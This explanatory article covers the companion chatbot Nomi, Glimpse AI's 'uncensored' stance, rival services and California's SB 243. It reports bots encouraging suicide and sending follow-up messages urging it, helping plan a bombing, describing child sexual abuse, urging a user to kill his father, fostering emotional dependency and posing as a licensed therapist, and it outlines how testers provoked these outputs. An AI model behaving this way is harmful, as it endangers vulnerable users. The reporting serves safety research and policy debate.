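# Nomi, Alex Cardinell and the debate over companion-chatbot safety

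## Companion chatbots and Nomi before 2025

Companion chatbots are AI chatbots built to sustain a personal relationship with the user, as a friend, partner or confidant. One of them, Nomi, has been run since 2023 by Glimpse AI, a small company led by its founder and chief executive, Alex Cardinell. The company allows conversations on almost any subject, including sexual and violent themes. In early 2025, testers reported that Nomi's bots had encouraged suicide and violence, and the company defended its approach. Cardinell had made much of the same defence in 2024, and two larger services, Replika and Character.AI, had already faced their own disputes.

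### What makes a chatbot a companion

Companion chatbots run on the same kind of language model as general assistants such as ChatGPT but serve a different purpose. *Artificial intelligence, real emotion* (Hadero, 2024) contrasts companion apps with general-purpose chatbots, which answer questions and help with homework. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes companions as products that companies market for friendship, emotional support, romance and relief from loneliness.

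Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent a month making 18 AI friends on six apps, including Nomi, Replika and Character.AI. He described the experience in *Meet Kevin's A.I. Friends* (2024), an episode of Hard Fork, the podcast he hosts with the journalist Casey Newton. To create each persona, Roose chose a type of relationship, personality traits and hobbies, wrote a paragraph of invented shared history, and on some apps generated a face. Although he knew the technology closely resembled ChatGPT's, he found that a name, an image and a backstory made the replies feel more personal.

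The app stores what the user tells it and draws on it in later conversations, so a reply about a bad week at work can refer to something from a month earlier. On a couple of the apps, Roose could even let his bots share what he had told each of them in private. Users can also role-play with a bot, making up a scene together that may be an adventure, a family life or a sexual encounter. Some bots also message users first. eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide for parents and users, describes an optional setting under which a Nomi (the company's name for each of its bots) may "carry out an activity" while the user is away and then send a message about it. Roose found some apps pushy, with messages asking why he had been silent for two hours.

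The average companion app had more than ten times as many user sessions a month as general assistant apps, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024). Cardinell had no exact number for Nomi but told Hard Fork that active users spent multiple hours a day with it. Someone who talks to a bot for that long and feels known by it is quite likely to turn to it in a crisis.

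### Nomi and the "unfiltered" principle

Roose observed that the largest AI companies were avoiding companionship in 2024, which left the business to smaller firms. Many of these firms adapted open-source language models to converse better or filter less. Glimpse AI is small even among them. The Banner, a news outlet in Baltimore, where Glimpse AI has its office, reported that the company had seven full-time employees and no outside funding.

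Axios reported that Nomi's in-house model drew on several open-source models. Cardinell said in Digital Trends' *Nomi is one of the most unsettling (and amazing) apps I've ever used* that the company had trained the model on its own data, but he kept most other details secret. A company that trains its own model has considerable control over how its chatbot responds to a user in distress.

The company's published principle on that responsibility was that Nomi "is built on freedom of expression" and that AI can live up to its potential only if it remains "unfiltered and uncensored". *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism* (Ciriello, 2025), by a University of Sydney lecturer who later tested the service, quotes this wording. The principle is not attributed to any individual, but Cardinell held much the same view. He told Digital Trends that "conversations with Nomis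 should be uncensored" and compared a company that imposed its morals on them to a stranger walking into a couple's bedroom with instructions.

The principle had limits in practice. Nomi allowed explicit conversation but not graphically explicit images, though some users found ways round the restriction. The Daily Dot's *'I don't want fights'* noted that the company had advertised "an uncensored AI companion with memory and a soul" and at some point dropped the word "uncensored".

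### Cardinell's case for companions and light moderation

Cardinell bases his argument on who the users are. On Hard Fork he described people with something they cannot yet tell anyone, such as a person realising that they are gay; carers whose friends have run out of sympathy; people who are widowed, divorced or gravely ill; and people who want an evening's escape, some of whom had cancelled Netflix. He said most users chose a romantic companion, though he thought they also wanted friendship and someone to listen. He said the bots almost never replace human beings but fill "a gap where there is no one", a point he also made to Axios and Digital Trends.

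He backed this with stories from users. One had told a Nomi about being abused as a child before telling any human. Another, depressed and in a loveless marriage, had started exercising and lost about 30 pounds. The stories may well be accurate, but Cardinell heard them from users who were pleased with his product, and they don't show how many others fared worse.

Newton suggested that bots that always support and never contradict their users might change what a generation of young people expects of others. Cardinell answered that he saw the reverse, with users learning from a Nomi that they were worth something, and added that the app was strictly for adults. Users declared their own age, however, and The Banner described the check as an honour system.

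Cardinell drew on the same stories to argue for light moderation. He said that someone halfway through describing abuse should not suddenly get a corporate notice that the subject is off limits. He preferred to give the bots what he called "a moral code" and trust them to judge each situation, and he thought a list of banned subjects could itself be dangerous. He said some things were plainly out of bounds but did not name them.

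Newton then asked what happens when a user mentions thoughts of self-harm. Cardinell again relied on the bot's judgement. He said that a Nomi with a long memory might be able to tell whether the trouble was work stress or something more serious, that users did not want a "hand scripted response", and that a Nomi could suggest a helpline, in character, if it decided to. Newton found it absurd to put staying in character first. He said that a human friend can notice when someone has begun to make a plan and can step in, and he did not believe that the software could do the same.

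### Trained behaviour and outside checks

A developer can try to make the model itself respond well through fine-tuning or a system prompt. eSafety defines fine-tuning as customising a model to perform specific tasks or behave in certain ways. A system prompt adds standing instructions about role, tone and limits. When this works, the user gets a safe answer in the companion's usual voice, informed by earlier conversations. Glimpse AI relied on this approach for conversation. According to The Banner, the company programmed its bots to steer harmful talk towards safer topics without breaking character.

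A developer can also put separate software around the model to check the user's message before the model receives it or the reply before the user sees it. The simplest form is a keyword block, which stops any message that contains a listed word. A classifier is a program that labels a message, for example as showing suicidal intent, and often scores how probable the label is. The operator chooses the score at which the service acts. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are not. When it acts, the service may withhold the reply, refer the user to a crisis line, or hand the conversation over. Chai, another companion app, told eSafety in 2025 that it switched flagged prompts to a different model, which it had trained to tell the user that the text was inappropriate.

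Cardinell's objection to keyword blocks is sound, because people use the same words for very different purposes. An adult describing what a relative did to them in childhood may use much of the same vocabulary as someone who wants an abusive story, and a word list cannot distinguish the two. Blocking the word "suicide" stops a request for a method, but it also cuts off someone who has finally managed to write that they are frightened of their own thoughts.

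A trained persona has the opposite weakness, because a model that has learned to be accepting may accept the wrong thing. Cardinell described a similar mechanism when Roose asked why so many companion chatbots turned romantic after Roose had told them to stay friends. Cardinell explained that training a bot not to reject a user's advances may also make it lean towards romance. In the same way, a bot that has learned never to judge can come to agree with a user who says that life is not worth living. Psychiatric Times (2025) warned that chatbots' strong tendency to validate can reinforce self-destructive thinking, and described how a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy with ten popular chatbots, several of which urged him to kill himself.

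The bots' trained behaviour is also inconsistent. On the podcast, Newton talked to one of Roose's bots, from an app called Kindroid, and told it falsely that Roose had spent money raised for a neighbour's medical bills on a trip to Hawaii. The bot replied that everyone has their moments. A few minutes later, it declined to help Newton with financial crimes and recommended freelance work. Nadeem Sarwar, a reporter for Digital Trends, began an innocent role-play with a Nomi bot and replied "go on" about a dozen times, and the bot ended up describing a violent attack on another person. When he objected, it apologised and asked about his day. Sarwar had not used a jailbreak, a deliberate attempt to make the model break its limits.

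A company can use both approaches at once. When Newton pressed him, Cardinell said there was "a good argument" for displaying help resources outside the Nomi's response while the bot went on talking in character. That largely answers his own complaint about scripted replies, because a crisis-response protocol, meaning a fixed procedure for messages about suicide or self-harm, doesn't have to script what the bot says.

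### Replika, 2021 to 2023

Eugenia Kuyda launched Replika in early 2017 to ease loneliness. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she said that users' interest in romance had somewhat surprised her team. By then, perhaps 40 per cent of users wanted a romantic partner.

One such partner figured in the treason case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who had what BBC News (2023) reported as an "emotional and sexual" relationship with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend he had created on Replika. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and he told an officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He was 19 at the time, based on the date of birth given in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023). He pleaded guilty to three charges on 3 February 2023, according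 to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*.

Ciriello later wrote that Chail planned the attack with the chatbot. According to the Slough Observer, however, the judge found that Chail had formed the intention to kill the Queen, done research and bought equipment before he became mentally unwell. The judge also found that by the time Chail entered the grounds, he had lost touch with reality and believed he would be reunited with Sarai in death. These findings are stronger evidence that the chatbot played a role in his delusions than that it played a role in the origin of the plan.

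On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. It cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and objected that Replika had no age check. New users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender.

That same month Luka restricted sexual content. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kuyda for The Cognitive Revolution, described the new limit as roughly PG-13. The timing does not prove that the Italian order caused the change. Devoted users were outraged. The Daily Dot reported that some described bots that led them into an erotic conversation and then froze as it became explicit. One would expect this if a new filter were blocking a persona still trained towards romance. Days before the uproar, in the first of her two conversations with Labenz, Kuyda had asked how much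 people would pay not to have their best friend taken away.

In late March Kuyda partly reversed the change, letting only users who had joined before 1 February 2023 return to the earlier version. The episode supports Cardinell's worry about companies that interrupt their customers' relationships. But the users' distress is weaker evidence against a service that sets its limits at the start, because they were losing something they already had.

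### Character.AI and the death of Sewell Setzer III

The complaint against Character.AI was that it had not restrained its bots enough in conversations with a child. The service offers many characters to talk to. In May 2024 Newton cited the company's figure of 3.5 million daily users and said many of them were young.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. According to The Daily Dot's summary, her lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had engaged her son in adult role-play and that its makers had designed it to be addictive. The parties have since settled, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), so the claims never went to trial.

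In December 2024 the parents of two more young users sued Character.AI, alleging that its bots had given explicit material to a nine-year-old and praised violence to a 17-year-old. The company would not discuss the litigation with The Daily Dot but pointed to new safety features for teenagers. Luke Stark, who studies AI at Western University in Ontario, told the outlet that focusing on children alone misses the point, since the technology is potentially dangerous for adults too.

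## The Nomi reports of early 2025 and the company's answers

In 2024, Cardinell asked people to trust a Nomi's judgement when a user was in trouble. Between February and April 2025, a podcaster, an academic and a children's advocacy group each reported that Nomi bots had produced harmful output when tested in such conversations. The company blamed misuse, and Cardinell said children should not be on the app.

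### Nowatzki's two conversations

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old from Minnesota, hosts a podcast of dramatic readings of his conversations with chatbots. With his wife's consent, he had been talking to a Nomi girlfriend called Erin for five months when, in late January 2025, the bot encouraged him to kill himself and told him how. He never intended to do it. Guo (2025) reported the exchange in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, published by MIT Technology Review on 6 February.

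The conversation was a deliberately absurd story. Nowatzki had led Erin into a love triangle, then told the bot that the other woman had shot Erin dead. The bot said a dead character could not keep talking, so he told it to speak from the afterlife, and it did. When he said he wanted to be where Erin was, the bot approved. He made clear that this meant killing himself, and the bot still approved and suggested methods. He pressed lightly for details and got them. Finally, he said his courage was failing and asked for encouragement, and the bot told him outright to do it.

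The plot explains some of this. Erin was already a ghost in the story, so her lover's wish to join her was an obvious next scene. Nowatzki called the bot a "yes-and" machine, after the way improvisers accept whatever a partner offers. But he had stepped far enough outside the story to make his meaning clear. The exchange also counts against Cardinell's suggestion that a long memory might help a Nomi recognise a crisis. Erin had months of history with Nowatzki, and the absurd scenes in it probably made the bot more likely to play along.

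Nowatzki wondered whether the story, or the personality he had chosen for Erin, had caused the result. In early February he tried again with a new bot, Crystal, on the default settings. He talked about despair and suicidal thoughts, and by his account the bot recommended methods within six prompts. He had also switched on the optional feature that lets a Nomi send messages first. The next day he found two. One urged him to carry out his supposed plan, and the other, sent later that day, praised his courage and told him not to have second thoughts.

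The two follow-up messages are especially worrying because they arrived while he was away from the app, so a filter that checks only what the user types would have missed them. Still, the repeat test was one conversation with one bot, and the man running it knew what he was looking for.

On Nomi's Discord chat server, Guo found several posts going back to 2023 in which other users described similar behaviour. In November of that year, one user wrote that a bot had gone "all in" on a suicide pact, then backed away when the user pressed it and said not to go through with it. The user did not answer Guo's request for comment, so the context of the conversation is unknown.

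### Censorship or guardrails

Nowatzki first posted his screenshots of the Erin conversation on Discord. A volunteer moderator took the post down as too sensitive and suggested a support ticket. In the ticket, Nowatzki asked for a "hard stop" whenever suicide, or anything that sounded like it, came up. He wrote that the company should at least add a notice giving 988, the number of the US suicide and crisis line, to each response.

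A customer support specialist at Glimpse AI replied that the company did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", although it cared about "the seriousness of suicide awareness". Nowatzki wrote back that the bots had no thoughts or feelings and that there was nothing wrong with censoring them. The specialist did not respond. Nowatzki then could not post on the Discord server for a week, and nobody told him why.

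The specialist made the censorship remark, but it was close to what Cardinell had said in 2024 about keeping conversations uncensored. Cardinell did not answer Guo's detailed questions about Nowatzki's case, the company's guardrails, or whether it let its bots discuss suicide. Instead, an unnamed representative wrote in an email that suicide had no simple answers and that "simple word blocks" and blanket refusals had severe consequences of their own. The representative said the company's approach was to keep teaching the AI to listen and to care about the user.

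On Nowatzki's case, the representative wrote in the email that "malicious users" could still get around "Nomi's natural prosocial instincts". The company welcomed "white hat" reports, which come from people who look for flaws so that they can be fixed. The representative did not explain what the instincts were and ignored follow-up questions.

The objection to word blocks is a fair response to the request for a hard stop, but not to the smaller request for a 988 notice, which blocks no words. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots' effects on mental health at the MIT Media Lab, told Guo that search engines and social media already show such messages automatically. Cardinell had seen merit in the idea when Newton pressed him, but neither the specialist nor the representative addressed it in the replies Guo quoted.

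Meetali Jain, executive director of the Tech Justice Law Clinic and a lawyer in the Setzer case, rejected the word "censorship", arguing that the company was applying it to mere guardrails, the ordinary rules and filters that keep harmful content out of a model's output. Jonathan May, a University of Southern California researcher who has worked on empathetic chatbots, called it irresponsible to ascribe a "self" to a model.

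Cardinell had argued against censoring what users talk about. Forbidding a bot to urge its user to die would not limit what the user can discuss. The specialist's reply extended the user's freedom of speech to the software, where the argument is much weaker.

Jain also thought the Nowatzki exchange was unusually clear evidence. In the Setzer case, Character.AI had argued in part that the boy's final conversation did not mention suicide. Jain answered that people can convey the meaning without using the word. Nowatzki's screenshots showed the bot explicitly discussing suicide and giving instructions.

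### Ciriello's role-play test

Raffaele Ciriello, a University of Sydney lecturer, began his own test of Nomi after a member of the public emailed him extensive records of its harmful output. He described the test in an April 2025 article in The Conversation, *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks*. Nowatzki's second test had shown how a bot treated someone who seemed to be in despair, while Ciriello mostly wanted to know how the service would handle common kinds of harmful requests.

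Ciriello got past the age check with a false birth date and a throwaway email address. Posing as a 45-year-old man on the web version, he created a character, described her as a sexually submissive 16-year-old, and selected the role-play and explicit modes. The conversation lasted less than 90 minutes and stayed within the free tier's 50 messages a day. The bot agreed to make the character a young child, described sexual violence, and gave advice on kidnapping and abusing a child. When he feigned guilt and suicidal thoughts, it encouraged him to end his life and gave instructions. When he said he wanted to take others with him, it helped him plan a bomb attack. It also called for violence against minorities and political opponents.

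In a statement to The Conversation that named no speaker, the company said users can easily jailbreak all major language models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It said it had asked Ciriello for evidence and he had refused, and it concluded that he had made a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt to manipulate or gaslight the model". It also said that Nomi had supported countless people and that several users had told the company Nomi saved their lives.

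The Conversation's editors added that they had sent the company a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript to protect Ciriello's confidentiality and limit legal liability. This weakens the report because readers can't see how often the bot refused before it complied or how hard Ciriello pushed. The company could have rebuilt much of the set-up from the article, which gives the character's description and the modes, but its statement mentions no attempt to do so.

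The accounts of saved lives may be true, but a bot that helps one user through a crisis can still urge another towards suicide. The accounts are a reason to keep the service running, but they don't justify leaving the fault unfixed. Ciriello also noted that Nomi's terms of service capped the company's liability for AI-related harm at US$100.

### Testers posing as teenagers

On 30 April Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, released the broadest of the three tests. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) lists Character.AI, Nomi, Replika "and others" among the products tested. The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says* (2025) identifies Snapchat's bot as one of the others. Psychiatrists from Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford Medicine, worked on the assessment. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney, of Common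 Sense Media, later told the US Senate that the testers had used accounts modelled on teenagers and covered self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises.

The testers easily got past the age gates. They found companions that took part in sexual role-play, gave dangerous advice and claimed to be real. In one exchange described in Sanford's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (2025), a researcher posing as a teenage girl told a companion she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the middle of the woods. It replied that a trip there together sounded like a fun adventure. According to Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, companions also supported testers who proposed dropping out of school or moving out without a plan.

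One Nomi exchange shows a different kind of harm. Duffy reported for CNN (*Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps*) that when researchers asked a bot whether having a real boyfriend made them unfaithful to it, the bot answered that being with someone else would be "a betrayal of that promise". The reply contains no forbidden subject, so neither a word list nor a classifier for suicidal messages would catch it. Common Sense Media therefore wanted companion apps examined for manipulation and emotional dependency as well as for the topics they allow.

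Common Sense Media rated companion apps "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18. According to its current description of its method, it weighs how likely a harm is against how serious it would be, so the rating is a judgement of risk, not a count of how often teenagers come to harm. The published findings mostly pool the apps, which makes it hard to tell whether Nomi did better or worse than Character.AI. Common Sense Media is also a campaigner, and was backing bills on companion chatbots in California and New York when it released the results. The transcripts are still real, but the campaigning is a reason to want the results for each app.

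This time Cardinell answered in his own name. He told CNN he agreed "that children should not use Nomi or any other conversational AI app" and said Nomi was for adults only. He supported stronger age gating "so long as those mechanisms fully maintain user privacy and anonymity". In a written statement to The Markup, he condemned "inappropriate usage of Nomi" and said the company was continuously strengthening its defences against misuse. The Markup noted that Nomi's representatives did not address the results.

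The condition about anonymity gives Cardinell wide discretion over which age checks to accept. An outside firm could check a user's age and tell Glimpse AI only that the user is an adult, but the firm would still have handled the evidence, and a strict reader of "fully" could reject even that. The worry about privacy also has support outside the company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued in a letter to a California legislator that age verification threatens everyone's privacy and free speech. But Nomi relied on users to state their own age, which did little to enforce its adults-only rule, and according to Ciriello the Google Play store rated the app for users aged 12 and over.

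Age gating would also have done nothing about Nowatzki's conversations. He was 46.

### The jailbreak defence

Glimpse AI's general claim about jailbreaks is correct, since a determined user can push any language model past its limits. Nowatzki and Ciriello were both red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail. That alone is no reason to dismiss what they found, and the company's representative had said it welcomed such reports. Their findings should be judged by whether a tester had to do something that the people at risk would not do.

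Nowatzki arguably did in his first conversation. He had spent months building a story in which his chatbot girlfriend was a ghost, which very few people in crisis would have done. His second conversation is much harder to dismiss. He did roughly what a suicidal user might well do, which is to open the app, leave the settings alone and write about despair. Nothing available to the bot showed that he was safe. Sarwar's role-play for Digital Trends turned violent without a jailbreak, which also suggests that harmful output did not require much effort from the user.

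Ciriello's prompts, though nothing like those of an ordinary lonely adult, may closely resemble those of someone who wants to abuse a child or plan an attack. A service needs safeguards against that person too. He apparently relied on the service's own settings and some persistence. By his account, the service accepted a sexual character described as 16 before the conversation had begun, which can be explained without gaslighting.

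A later test did have a transcript. ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025) reported in September that Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional from the Australian state of Victoria, had screen-recorded a conversation in which a Nomi bot encouraged him to murder his father. He was posing as a 15-year-old. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, saw the whole transcript, according to RNZ's *AI chatbot hatches murder scheme* (2025). But dev.ua's *You should stab him in the heart* noted that McCarthy had set the bot up in advance to talk about violence and knives. Nowatzki's repeat therefore remains the better evidence of what a bot did without special settings.

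We can't learn from these tests how often ordinary users meet such output. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs Brainstorm, told Sanford that harmful behaviour had appeared so quickly in testing that it was probably not rare. That is plausible, but speed in a test mostly reflects how easily someone looking for a failure can find one.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark tested a range of therapy and companion bots with simulated cases. The bots endorsed harmful actions 32 per cent of the time across 60 scenarios, according to Fox News' *Child psychiatrist addresses concerns over AI*. The figure covers several services and depends on which scenarios Clark chose to write. TIME's *The Risks of Kids Getting AI Therapy from a Chatbot* describes a conversation in which a Nomi bot claimed to be a licensed therapist and suggested an "intimate date"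 to Clark, who was posing as a troubled 15-year-old.

Guo reported that Nomi had 120,000 downloads, compared with 51 million for Character.AI, and that Nomi users chatted for an average of 41 minutes a day, well below the multiple hours Cardinell had claimed for active users. Nomi's users still have so many conversations that even a rare failure would reach somebody. Measuring how often such failures occur would require a sample of ordinary conversations, which outside testers did not have.

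### What the critics wanted

Nowatzki's requests were the most modest, and the company could have met at least the second on its own. Ciriello called on lawmakers to consider banning companions that build emotional connections without essential safeguards, including detecting a mental health crisis and directing the user to professional help. He wanted regulators to impose large fines on providers whose chatbots incite illegal acts, and to shut down repeat offenders. He noted that eSafety had promised tough action but had not yet taken any against an AI companion.

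Common Sense Media wanted no one under 18 to use companion apps. It also wanted age assurance, meaning any method of checking, estimating or inferring a user's age, to go beyond self-declaration. Character.AI, the only one of the three main services that admitted teenagers, objected that many teenagers used its service in very positive ways. It had already added a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they mention suicide or self-harm, much like the notice Nowatzki had asked Nomi for. Vasan told Sanford that there was anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as less loneliness, but she wanted more studies before deciding whether the apps were suitable for children.

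The missing failure rate matters more to the case for a ban than to the case for a crisis notice. A ban would take Nomi away from adults who say it helped them, so a government should want to know how common the harm is before imposing one. A crisis notice would be a very small burden and would be worth having even if a bot encouraged suicide only once in a million conversations, so the evidence of early 2025 was already enough to justify it.

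Meador, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, cited Guo's article in a statement that September. According to Sanford, Cardinell wrote in a June post that the company had taken new safety measures since Nowatzki's complaint.

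## California's SB 243 and the bills that followed

On 13 October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a bill by state senator Steve Padilla that requires companion-chatbot services to keep a crisis-response protocol. The law gave Californians roughly the notice that Nowatzki had asked Nomi for earlier that year, although the legislative documents do not show that his case contributed to it. A stricter law on children's use followed in September 2026. Three other bills stalled, including one whose official analysis cites Nowatzki's case.

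### How far the Nomi reports reached lawmakers

California committee staff analyse each bill before a hearing and set out the evidence and arguments for and against it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), written for a hearing on 8 April, relied on two Character.AI cases: Sewell Setzer's death and a Texas lawsuit over a 17-year-old with autism. Padilla's statement mentioned only "a teenager in Florida". The staff quoted a 2024 MIT Technology Review essay on addictive AI, but not Guo's article about Nomi in the same magazine.

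The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis, also titled *Companion chatbots* (2025), followed in July. It named Replika and Character.AI and added the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot called Eliza. One line describes bots telling users to die so that they could reunite with their AI companions. The staff took it from a Futurism article about ChatGPT, though it sounds very like Nowatzki's first conversation. Neither analysis mentions Nomi, and neither does the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), which senators received before their final vote in September.

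Nomi may have influenced SB 243 indirectly through Common Sense Media, which tested the app and also backed the bill. But Common Sense was already a registered supporter on 8 April, three weeks before it released its test results, and the bill contained a crisis protocol by then. The letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted was about addictive design and children's relationships and named no app. The tests may well have shaped what Common Sense told lawmakers in private. By September, the organisation was no longer on the list of supporters, and the floor analysis does not explain why.

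In April 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 1988, *Companion chatbots* (2026), listed Nowatzki's conversation among harms linked to chatbots and cited Guo. The staff placed it under "Harm to self", although Nowatzki had been testing the bot and was never in danger. Five days later, the committee's analysis of AB 2023, also titled *Companion chatbots* (2026), named Nomi as an app that its maker markets for friendship, romance and therapy. It also cited a December 2025 letter from 42 state attorneys general to AI companies, including Nomi. Both analyses treated Nomi as one example among many.

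### What changed between April and October 2025

The Assembly removed much of Padilla's original proposal. The main differences between the April bill and the signed law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), are as follows.

| Subject | Bill in April 2025 | Law signed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps to stop bots giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use | No provision |
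| Reminders that the bot is AI | For all users, at the start and every three hours | For any user if a reasonable person would take the bot for a human; every three hours for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for what users express, with a crisis referral | A protocol to prevent such content from the bot, with a crisis referral when users express it |
| Annual report | How often users showed suicidal thoughts, and how often a bot raised the subject | How many crisis referrals the operator issued, and its protocols, from July 2027 |
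| Outside audits | Regular audits by a third party | No provision |
| Suits by injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same |

The April wording of the suicide provision covered only what a user expressed, so the protocol might not have applied to a bot that brought up suicide unprompted. The signed law also covers what the bot produces.

The change to the annual report removed a valuable measure. A count of how often bots raised suicide would have been the closest thing to the figure that outside testers of Nomi could not obtain. It would not have been a failure rate, because a bot may raise the subject to help. A count of referrals is much harder to interpret, since a low number may mean that few users were in distress or that the classifier missed them.

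Lawmakers probably made this change to avoid a constitutional challenge. In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Judiciary warned that the counts might conflict with X Corp. v. Bonta, a 2024 case in which a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate subjects such as hate speech. The staff noted that Padilla was interested in narrowing the wording.

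### Nowatzki's second conversation under SB 243

SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion-chatbot platform to users in California. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Nomi fits this definition. Most of the law's duties took effect on 1 January 2026.

Nowatzki lives in Minnesota, and his test came before the law. If a Californian repeated it in 2026, with a new bot on the default settings, and wrote about despair and suicidal thoughts, the law would require Glimpse AI to have a protocol for sending the user a notice with a referral to a hotline or text line. The company would also have to publish details of the protocol on its website. Without a protocol, the law would forbid it to let its bots talk to users.

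The bot in Nowatzki's test recommended suicide methods and the next day sent two messages urging him to act. The protocol would have to cover both, because the duty to prevent suicide content is not limited to replies. The law requires the operator to maintain a protocol "for preventing" such content, but does not explicitly require it to work every time. A company with no safeguards would clearly be in breach, while one whose reasonable safeguards failed once would have an arguable defence.

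The law also would not require the "hard stop" Nowatzki had asked for, and the bot could keep talking after the notice appeared, much as Cardinell had suggested to Newton.

A tester in Nowatzki's position, who merely recorded the bot's failure, would probably have no claim for damages either. The law's private right of action lets people sue without waiting for a public authority, but only if they have suffered "injury in fact". The Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained this as a concrete harm that is actual or imminent, and gave the example of a user who gets no crisis referral and then suffers a mental health episode. A user whom the bot had pushed into a crisis could therefore sue.

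### A 15-year-old with a false birth date

If a 15-year-old in California opens a Nomi account with a false birth date, the crisis protocol still applies because it covers users of any age. So does the requirement that every operator display a general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

SB 243's extra protections apply only to a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". The operator must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. If a minor gives a false birth date and Glimpse AI has no other information about their age, it doesn't owe them these protections.

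The law is harder to apply when a teenager later mentions being 15 in the chat. The company then has the information on its servers, but perhaps no employee has read it. SB 243 does not define "knows", so a court could rule either way on whether the company knew the user was a minor. The law also doesn't require operators to check users' ages, so a company that avoids finding out has fewer duties than one that checks.

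SB 243 gives even known minors only limited protection from sexual role-play in text. It covers explicit images and direct encouragement to engage in sexual conduct, but a written scene between a bot and a child might contain neither. Much of what Common Sense's testers found on companion apps was of this kind.

### Objections to the law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed SB 243 on free-speech grounds. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, it argued that requiring a protocol for conversations about suicide regulates speech by its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so the state must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The foundation accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest, but objected that nobody could tell what would count as a sufficient protocol.

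That complaint has some merit, but it applies more to the duty to prevent suicide content than to the duty to refer users to a hotline. Operators know exactly what a hotline notice is, but "suicide content" could include a conversation with a bereaved parent. A cautious company might block that conversation, which is the outcome Cardinell had warned about.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later replied more broadly that the First Amendment protects people, and that text a language model generates by itself does not express anyone's view. The judge in the Setzer case had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the claim go forward. But the parties settled, so the case will not produce an appeal ruling on the point.

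Industry groups led by TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce said the definition was too broad and would cover general-purpose models, whose users did not need repeated reminders that they were talking to a machine. The final law partly met these objections by limiting the three-hour reminder to known minors and exempting customer-service bots, many video-game characters and simple voice assistants. It did not exempt ChatGPT, and the case of Adam Raine supports that choice. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which, his family's lawsuit alleges, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts.

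In 2026, the California Broadband & Video Association asked the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to adopt the definition in New York's companion law, which it said was narrower than California's. The version it proposed covers only software designed, marketed or optimised to simulate a sustained relationship. The software must also remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Nomi would probably meet every condition. A general assistant that waits for the user to raise a subject might not, even if a lonely user had come to depend on it, so California's test of what a chatbot is "capable of" is safer, though vaguer.

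The same coalition wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 243, because it worried that private suits could punish a company for a glitch that delayed one reminder. The injury requirement largely prevents such suits, since nobody has a claim over a late reminder that caused no harm. It does less to address the coalition's other worry, that companies will settle weak claims privately.

Another difficulty is that people in danger do not always say so outright, a point Jain had raised in the Setzer case. SB 243 requires a referral when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation but does not specify how well an operator must detect it. It requires only "evidence-based methods" of measurement, in the section on annual reports. A service that searches for the word "suicide" might claim to comply and still miss a conversation like Setzer's.

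### The veto of AB 1064 and the ballot measure

Hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Common Sense had sponsored. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the original version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and made developers classify their systems by potential harm. The narrower final version prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence or of engaging in sexual interactions.

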